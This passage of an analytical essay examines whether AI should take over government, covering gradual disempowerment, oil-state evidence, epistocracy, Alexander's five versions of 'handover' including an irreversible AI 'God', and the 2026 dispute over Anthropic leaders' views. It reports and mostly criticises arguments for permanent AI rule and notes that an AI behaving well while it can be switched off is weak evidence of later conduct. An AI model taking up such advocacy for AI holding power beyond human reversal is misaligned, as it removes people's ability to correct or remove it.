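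There is a serious democratic case for stronger control from the top. Voters can remove a president but not a tax inspector, so if officials carry out only the policies they like, an election may change very little. In an order of February 2025, the US president argued that the government is accountable to Americans only if the president they elected supervises the officials who hold executive power. Weber, too, wanted politicians to set the state's aims.

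This case is strong against an official who stalls a lawful policy because it seems unwise, but much weaker against one who refuses an illegal order, because that official is upholding a law passed by an elected legislature. Congress is also elected, and it decides how the government spends its money. Schneier and Sanders accuse DOGE of disrupting those decisions. They add that the administration fired independent inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, and that for months it was unclear who was in charge of DOGE. Voters can't easily hold a president responsible for an organisation if they don't know who runs it.

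In practice an official may not know whether an order is legal. So even someone who accepts presidential control has a reason to want some of the friction that Livermore defends, because it leaves time to ask a court.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kapp needed officials for only a few days, whereas Jan Kulveit and his co-authors are concerned with a state's lasting need for its people. Gradual disempowerment is their thesis that people could lose influence over their institutions step by step as AI replaces human participation, without any AI seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues build it from six claims:

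1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce things that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, for example by voting, and also just by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. If AI does this work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some existing incentives already reward harmful results, and AI may pursue them more effectively than people do.
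5. Trouble spreads between systems. A company that grows rich from AI can pay for political campaigns, then use the laws it obtains to grow richer.
6. If all these systems drift together, people may eventually be unable to influence them at all, or even to secure what they need to live.

Kulveit and colleagues consider how AI could weaken citizens' hold on the state through taxes, force and law. A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. A government that relies on human soldiers and police can't treat the population they come from too badly, because they may refuse to defend the government. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may find them too complicated to use.

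Hypothetical figures illustrate the tax argument. Suppose a government collects £600 billion a year in tax from people's work, and a strike for voting rights would cost it 5 per cent of that, or £30 billion. If granting those rights would cost £20 billion, the government saves money by granting them. Now suppose AI companies pay most of the tax and people's work brings in only £100 billion. A strike that cuts this by 5 per cent costs £5 billion, so the government saves money by waiting it out.

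Ministers might still give way because they believe in the reform or fear losing an election. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections could continue, but expect them to matter less as politicians depend on AI for advice on what to pass and what existing law means. Public services might improve in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues think governments will adopt AI regardless, because it is cheaper than staff and doesn't challenge orders, and because a country that refuses it may fall behind its rivals.

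The later steps of the argument are the most speculative. As long as people own the AI companies and can direct them, power seems more likely to pass to a few owners and politicians than to be lost by everybody. Defenders of the thesis can reply that competition may force owners to give up control to AI, since a firm that keeps people in charge could lose to one that does not. Most citizens would lose their influence either way, but courts and voters can act against identifiable owners more easily than against competition that nobody controls.

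### Evidence from oil states

Nobody has observed a state that runs on AI, so Kulveit and colleagues look instead at "rentier states", which live largely on income from oil or other resources. Such a government can tax its people lightly and use the resource income to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. The theory is that people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government, and less to bargain with.

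In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and several other factors. He found some support for three explanations: governments used low taxes and generous spending to reduce the pressure for democracy, they spent more on their security forces, and oil wealth did not bring the changes in education and work that tend to accompany democracy elsewhere. Only the first two closely resemble the argument about AI.

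Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries differ in many ways. The Gulf monarchies were undemocratic before anyone found oil there. A dictator may also ruin the rest of the economy, which makes a country look more dependent on oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past, using data that went back to 1800 for some countries. If oil causes dictatorship, growing reliance on oil should leave a country less democratic than it would otherwise have been. They found no such general tendency, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

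Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that treating the long period as a whole obscures a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then many governments nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil had been an obstacle to democracy only since about 1980.

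This reply is persuasive because the theory concerns money that reaches the government, not oil in the ground. But it supports a narrower conclusion than Kulveit and colleagues need. Oil seems to help existing dictatorships survive, but there is less evidence that it turns secure democracies into dictatorships. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and remains one.

Comparing AI to oil may understate the risk in one respect. An oil state still needs soldiers, police, doctors and clerks, and it often spends heavily on its citizens because it fears them. A state with automated security forces might not have to buy its citizens' loyalty. But a government could tax AI companies only if they were within its reach. If most of the profits went to a few companies abroad, it would be short of money and might depend on its citizens as much as before.

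### A state that is too strong or too weak

Gradual disempowerment is mainly the worry that people will become unnecessary to the state. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) adds the possibility that the state itself becomes unnecessary or powerless. It draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong. If the state overpowers society, the result is a "despotic Leviathan". If the state is too weak to keep order or enforce rights, people live under an "absent Leviathan", often dominated by whoever is strongest locally.

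AGI could push a country out of the corridor between a despotic state and one too weak to govern. Officials who can use it to watch everyone and enforce every rule might make the state despotic. But companies and private groups will also have AGI. If they provide security or settle disputes better than the government does, people may stop regarding the government as legitimate, and it may lose the ability to govern them. Bullock and colleagues examine how these pressures affect individual officials' decisions, the structure of agencies and the democratic process. They recommend technology that protects privacy, institutions that keep meaningful human oversight, and new ways for citizens to take part.

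DOGE tried to give the president tighter control over agencies while cutting their ability to serve people. Schneier and Sanders write that about 30,000 Americans a year die while waiting for a decision on disability benefits, and that the cuts could double this number. AI could have sped up the preliminary review of those claims. Disabled people don't gain a stronger hold on the state when an agency has too few staff to oppress them.

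More capable software will not necessarily make the state stronger. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model flagged firms as fraudulent and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department was still slow to act because it had no clear procedure for using the results.

The corridor is a useful picture, but nobody can reliably measure how close a country is to either edge. The picture also doesn't show which reforms are safe. The same AI system that lets an agency find tax cheats could help it find critics, so a reform's safety depends heavily on who controls the system and who can inspect its use.

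### Why people feel they lose control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people in the United Kingdom react when they read about AI in public administration. They analysed answers from 1,198 people, who each read three short descriptions, one each about taxes, welfare benefits and assessing the risks of releasing a defendant on bail.

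For each topic, people were randomly assigned to read one of five descriptions. One described human officials doing the work. Another described AI doing it and stressed the benefits. The other three also stressed the benefits of AI, but each added a different warning: that the government would come to depend on AI and lose human expertise, that people could not fully contest the AI's decisions, or that nobody could properly see how the AI reached them. After each description, people rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the government and how much they felt that control over important decisions was slipping away.

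The purely favourable description of AI raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points. Compared with human officials, descriptions of AI that included a warning raised the sense of lost control from 4.14 to about 5.4 and lowered trust. All three warnings had similar effects. About two-thirds of the people who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

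Wuttke and colleagues think this could lead to "failure by success". Faster services would win people's trust and encourage governments to use more AI, until the public noticed that its use had become hard to challenge or reverse. The favourable version gives this some support, because people trusted the government more but felt they had less control over it. But the experiment measured people's reactions within minutes of reading a few paragraphs, so it can't show how opinion would develop over years of using real services.

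The warnings also make the comparison uneven. Nobody was warned that human officials can be impossible to understand or challenge, as Dutch parents discovered when they fought the tax authority. Such a warning would probably have made people feel less in control too. No version described an AI system whose decisions people could quickly appeal to an official with the power to overturn them, so the results don't show how much of the lost sense of control this would restore.

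## If an AI governed better than people do, what would be lost?

In the British experiment, a favourable description of AI in public services made people trust the government more but feel less in control of it. Someone who judges governments only by their results could reply that feeling less in control is no reason to refuse better services. On that view, the most competent should govern, so an AI should govern if it becomes the most competent.

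### The case for rule by the competent

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the American philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. He compares the electorate to a jury that ignores the evidence or convicts a defendant because it dislikes his looks. Nobody would think the defendant owed such a verdict any respect. Brennan argues that most voters know little about politics and have hardly any reason to learn, since one vote almost never changes a result. Yet together they can start a war or wreck an economy, and their choice binds people who voted the other way. He concludes that people have a right to competent government, that democracy is a tool, like a hammer, and that we should replace it if we find a better one.

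Brennan considers several replacements, including an exam for voters and a council of experts that could veto laws but not make them. In another, everybody votes, takes a short quiz on basic political facts, and gives details such as their income and where they live. Statisticians then estimate how the whole population would have voted if everyone had got full marks.

Suppose a region with equal numbers of urban and rural voters is deciding whether to close its village hospitals and build a better one in the city. On a test of political knowledge, 500 urban voters and 100 rural voters get full marks. Of these, 300 urban voters and 20 rural voters favour closure. If only those 600 votes counted, closure would win with 53 per cent. Brennan's method weights each group by its share of all voters, which is one half. Estimated support is then the average of 60 and 20 per cent, which is 40 per cent,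 so the hospitals stay open.

The correction works only for differences that the statisticians have recorded. Rural voters with full marks may be more likely than their neighbours to own a car, and so mind the closure less, in which case even 40 per cent is too high. The philosopher David Estlund has raised the more general problem that educated people may share biases that do more harm than their education does good, and that nobody may be able to identify those biases in advance.

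Brennan supports epistocracy only if it would work better in practice, and he would start with small trials. His method still relies on votes to find out what people want.

### Alexander's case for handover

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who had defended some expert policies against Glen Weyl, went much further in "Against Against Handover", an essay of October 2026. Handover means deliberately giving political control to trusted AI systems. It differs from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, which could happen without anyone choosing it. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander separates "handoverism" from "successionism", the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humanity's expense. Handoverists, whose view Alexander finds plausible, put human interests first but think that aligned AIs, meaning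 ones that reliably share those interests, may serve them best by being in charge.

Government by AI sounds less strange if we think of the state as a provider of services. Few people would insist that a human process their tax return if a machine made fewer mistakes. If an AI could run hospitals and prevent wars better than any minister, more people would die if ministers stayed in charge. Madison Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that supporters often point to self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show these cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

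A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, but a government has to choose its aims as well as pursue them. The car's good safety record is no evidence about whether a country should spend more on the old or the young. A supporter could reply that a very capable AI would also know what people want, perhaps better than an election can reveal, but it would still have to decide whose wishes should give way when they conflict.

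Alexander distinguishes five versions of handover. Their names suggest quite different answers to the question of who could take power back:

| Version | Arrangement the name suggests | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | A guardian that lets politicians govern but steps in if they cross certain lines, as Turkey's army did in the name of Kemal Atatürk | Voters could change ordinary policies, but not the lines or the guardian |
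| President Claude | An AI that holds a political office | Voters or a legislature, if the office keeps its usual limits |
| Parliament of Angels | Many AIs that debate and decide together | Citizens, if they can recall their representatives |
| Night Watchman | An AI that only keeps the peace | Probably nobody, though people would decide everything else |
| God | An AI that arranges the world as it thinks best | Only the AI |

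On this reading, how much work an AI does is a poor guide to how firmly it holds power. A Kemalist AI might do nothing for years and still hold power more firmly than President Claude, which would make decisions every day. Voters could remove President Claude at the next election, but nobody could overrule the Kemalist AI when it acted.

Being able to reverse a handover to AI matters even to people who care only about results. Suppose human government scores 0 points a year, a benevolent AI government would score 10, and a harmful one would lose 100. People are 90 per cent sure that their AI is benevolent. If the handover is permanent, the expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 point a year, or −50 over fifty years. If people can notice a harmful AI and remove it after one year, the expected score over fifty years is 0.9 × 500 − 0.1 × 100 = 440. At 95 per cent confidence, the permanent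 handover becomes worthwhile, with an expected score of 225, but the reversible one still scores higher, at 470.

A permanent handover to an AI is as good as a revocable one only if people are certain that the AI is aligned. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes a passage in which Alexander assumes something close to that certainty. He imagines that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned, then asks why they shouldn't simply tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". A supporter of permanent handover could add that a dictator might seize the power to remove the AI. Wolfgang Kapp, who led the failed Berlin coup of 1920, would have welcomed such a power over the government officials who refused to serve him.

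A right to take back control would also be of little use if nobody remembered how to govern. Officials who only review an AI's proposals may lose the ability to write their own, and nothing will expose the loss while the AI does well. Max Weber described this kind of dependence on a bureaucracy, but a revolutionary government could keep the old clerks, and people taking over from an AI would have no experienced clerks to rely on.

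### Tocqueville's and Mill's benevolent rulers

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, worried about a government that would treat its people kindly. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined an immense power that provides for citizens' security, foresees their needs and manages their main concerns. He wrote that it would resemble a parent, except that it would try to keep people in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. It would use a web of small rules to soften and direct people's wills without breaking them.

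Tocqueville did not think elections would solve this. He expected citizens to stop being dependent just long enough to pick a master, and to choose badly because they had lost the habit of managing their own affairs. If he was right, voters might keep the legal power to dismiss President Claude but gradually lose the ability to judge when they should.

Tocqueville's *The Old Regime and the Revolution* describes French villages that needed a decision of the royal council before they could repair a church roof damaged by the wind. He had also met Europeans who regarded the state of their own street as the business of a powerful stranger called the government, while the citizens of New England ran their towns themselves. The contrast suggests that people governed from above stop trying to run their own affairs, but New England also differed from France in religion, wealth and much else. The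 French villagers may also have stopped trying because the council was so slow, a fault that an AI would not share.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best system if the despot were good. For the sake of argument, he supposed a good despot able to supervise everything. The result, he wrote, would be "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He asked what kind of human beings such a government would produce. He thought few people would take the trouble to think about public questions if their thoughts couldn't affect anything, so he expected their minds and sympathies to narrow to private life.

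Mill also judged governments by their results, but he counted their effect on people's abilities as one of those results. A well-meaning AI could therefore accept his argument and leave some decisions to people so that they kept learning. But Mill thought people learned from real responsibility, such as jury service or a parish office, where a mistake hurts somebody. If an AI stepped in before every serious mistake, people would be left with exercises, a little like the hungry children practising self-control over their soup in B. F. Skinner's *Walden Two*.

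Mill's claim is partly testable. The political scientist John Gastil and colleagues compared Americans whose criminal jury reached a verdict with others whose service ended without one. Those who had reached a verdict were somewhat more likely to vote in later elections. This supports Mill, though it doesn't show that their judgement improved. Brennan thinks politics usually makes people worse, because they come to treat it like a football match and despise the other side's supporters. Both effects could be real, since jurors have to listen to the evidence and reach a decision together, while party supporters don't.

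Mill did not trust everyone equally. He wanted educated people to have extra votes. He also worked for the East India Company and defended despotic rule over peoples he considered not yet ready for liberty. His defence of despotism is a reason to be wary of any ruler who promises to educate people for self-government, because the ruler also decides when they are ready.

### Estlund on knowledge and authority

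Estlund would object to rule by an AI even if it left people as capable as ever. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines telling an expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He divides the argument for rule by the wise into three claims: that some political answers are better than others, that some people know those answers better than the rest, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. He accepts the first two and rejects the third.

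A doctor may know which treatment is best, but a patient can still refuse it. Brennan would answer that the patient mostly risks his own health, whereas voters impose their mistakes on everybody. A majority also rules over a minority that never agreed to obey it.

Estlund replies that all political power needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept. Reasonable people can disagree about who the wise are, so putting any particular group in charge fails this test. Giving everyone an equal vote avoids ranking anyone above anyone else, but so does tossing a coin. He therefore thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than chance.

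An AI that had outperformed every human expert for decades could weaken one part of this reply, because it would be harder to reasonably deny that the AI knew more about economics or disease. People could still reasonably reject how it weighed liberty against safety. A referendum might give the AI a mandate, but today's voters would be deciding for people not yet born, who could accept or refuse the arrangement only if it remained reversible.

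### The dispute of autumn 2026

In her essay of 11 November 2026, Teslo describes a man building AI at a large company who told her he did not want rule by an AI. He saw no other possible outcome once companies achieved superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he thought it better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that humanity would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation it no longer directed. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to this arrangement. She also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

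Her estimate of how common the belief is has spread more widely than her argument. Parekh reports it as 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. The estimate is based on conversations, not a survey, and includes people who hold "some version" of the view, even if they are merely resigned to it.

Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described this resignation in an October lecture at Harvard, which he adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry expect AI to take over running companies and governments because they share an intuition that this is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. Resignation is a weak reason to hand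 over control. Weber also thought nobody could stop the advance of bureaucracy, but he still asked how people could counter it.

The blogger Jack Despain Zhou doubts that the AI in Alexander's "God" could exist. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), he argues that every person and every group is a coalition of conflicting wills, so there is no single human will for an AI to be aligned with. A permanent settlement would create permanent losers, and he thinks they would be right to reject it, as he does himself ("I do not consent").

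An essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought argues for handing power over to AIs that reflect carefully on moral questions, because they are more likely than people to get the answers right. It responds to the objection that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that the present course may disenfranchise far more beings, namely future digital minds. This response depends on whether such minds will exist and have interests that matter. Even if they do, it supports only giving them a say, not letting them rule.

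#### What Amodei denied

On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. He also mentioned an old company slide that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day. Amanda Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and argued that even if a single ruler could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

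This is close to Estlund's position, and Amodei applied it only to government. A second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), quotes him as saying that more independence for AI is "clearly desirable in many cases", such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The denial and the original report are therefore largely compatible, since people can let an AI make some decisions without giving up free will or control of the government.

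His earlier remarks mostly fit the same distinction. In February he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but he has also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they decide worse. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he sketched a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. This passage is the hardest to fit, because deciding who gets what is a large part of politics. He offered the idea only as one possibility, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

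In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the denial is consistent with everything he knows Amodei has said in public. Connor Williams (2026) disagrees in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh mentions one such leader, the co-founder Tom Brown, who said in 2025 that he expected a "handoff". Brown's remark is better evidence about the company than about Amodei, and Brown may expect a handoff without wanting one. The public record supports the claim that Amodei has taken the possibility of AI rule seriously, but not the claim that he is lying about opposing it.

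In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely asks what Amodei means by democracy, rather than what he privately believes. Lovely recalls that Amodei once suggested representative governments might have a say in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic's AI should behave. Amodei added that he wouldn't do this yet "because the legislative process is so slow". That puts efficiency ahead of legitimacy, at least for now, though Amodei said in November that society should never do so. Lovely mainly objects that a democratic process would start with the question of whether to build such a technology at all.

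#### The missing alternative

Other executives have rejected handover too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it a "terrible idea". Mowshowitz doubts any of them has a better plan. He thinks most AI companies know people don't want a handover, so they talk about doing something democratic and hope a solution will turn up. He considers every alternative he has seen either worse or too unstable to last.

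One of Mowshowitz's examples is the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal that people stay in control by using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others and keep ahead of them. Mowshowitz points out that this would require limiting how fast AI improves, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce a limit. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan Mowshowitz considers both different from handing control to AI and no more likely to fail.

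His argument does not make it legitimate to hand government over to AI. If companies can build superintelligence only by ending self-government, that may be a reason not to build it. But Amodei and Altman still have to answer his argument, because they oppose AI rule while building systems that could outcompete every human institution. That position is coherent only if somebody can say what would keep people in charge.

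### Benevolence, proof and self-rule

Critics of handing government to an AI often conflate three objections: that the AI may not be benevolent, that nobody could verify that it is, and that self-government matters even under a benevolent AI. The history of bureaucracy is relevant to each in a different way.

Robodebt, Australia's unlawful debt scheme, gives some support to the worry that an AI government could do harm without meaning to. The officials behind it did not set out to hurt anyone, but they had promised savings and kept pursuing them after the harm was obvious. Developers similarly train AI systems to score well on measures that may leave out something important. The analogy is only partial, because the officials were protecting careers and budgets that an AI need not have. Such cases show how a capable administration can do harm without malice, but they do not show how likely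 an AI is to do so.

The worry about verification has the strongest historical support. Officials misled the Australian Ombudsman who investigated Robodebt, and his report did not expose the scheme as unlawful. In Weber's account, the Kaiser had to check his officials by reading other officials' reports. Citizens under an AI government would probably learn how well it was doing from information that the AI had gathered and summarised. Before giving an AI power, they could test it far more thoroughly than they could test any official. But if an AI behaves well while people can still switch it off, that is limited evidence of how it will behave when they can't. Voters face the same problem with a politician who promises to give up emergency powers later.

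History offers much less evidence for the claim that self-government matters in itself. No past government was reliably benevolent and also able to prove it, so nobody can examine a case in which people lost only self-rule. History does show that many people want to govern themselves. Weber's farm labourers left the most secure jobs in the countryside because they didn't want their children to serve a master. But this desire doesn't prove that self-rule should outweigh lives saved, and historical evidence can't confirm or refute Estlund's moral claim that knowledge confers no right to rule. Tocqueville's and Mill's claim about passive citizens is partly empirical, because researchers can study whether people lose abilities they no longer use, but they can't determine how much that loss should count by studying it.

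Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines towards independence from the United States, is remembered for saying that he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. He reasoned that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own. Brennan could accept this argument for being able to reverse mistakes, but Estlund's argument would still apply if the government were perfect and everybody knew it.
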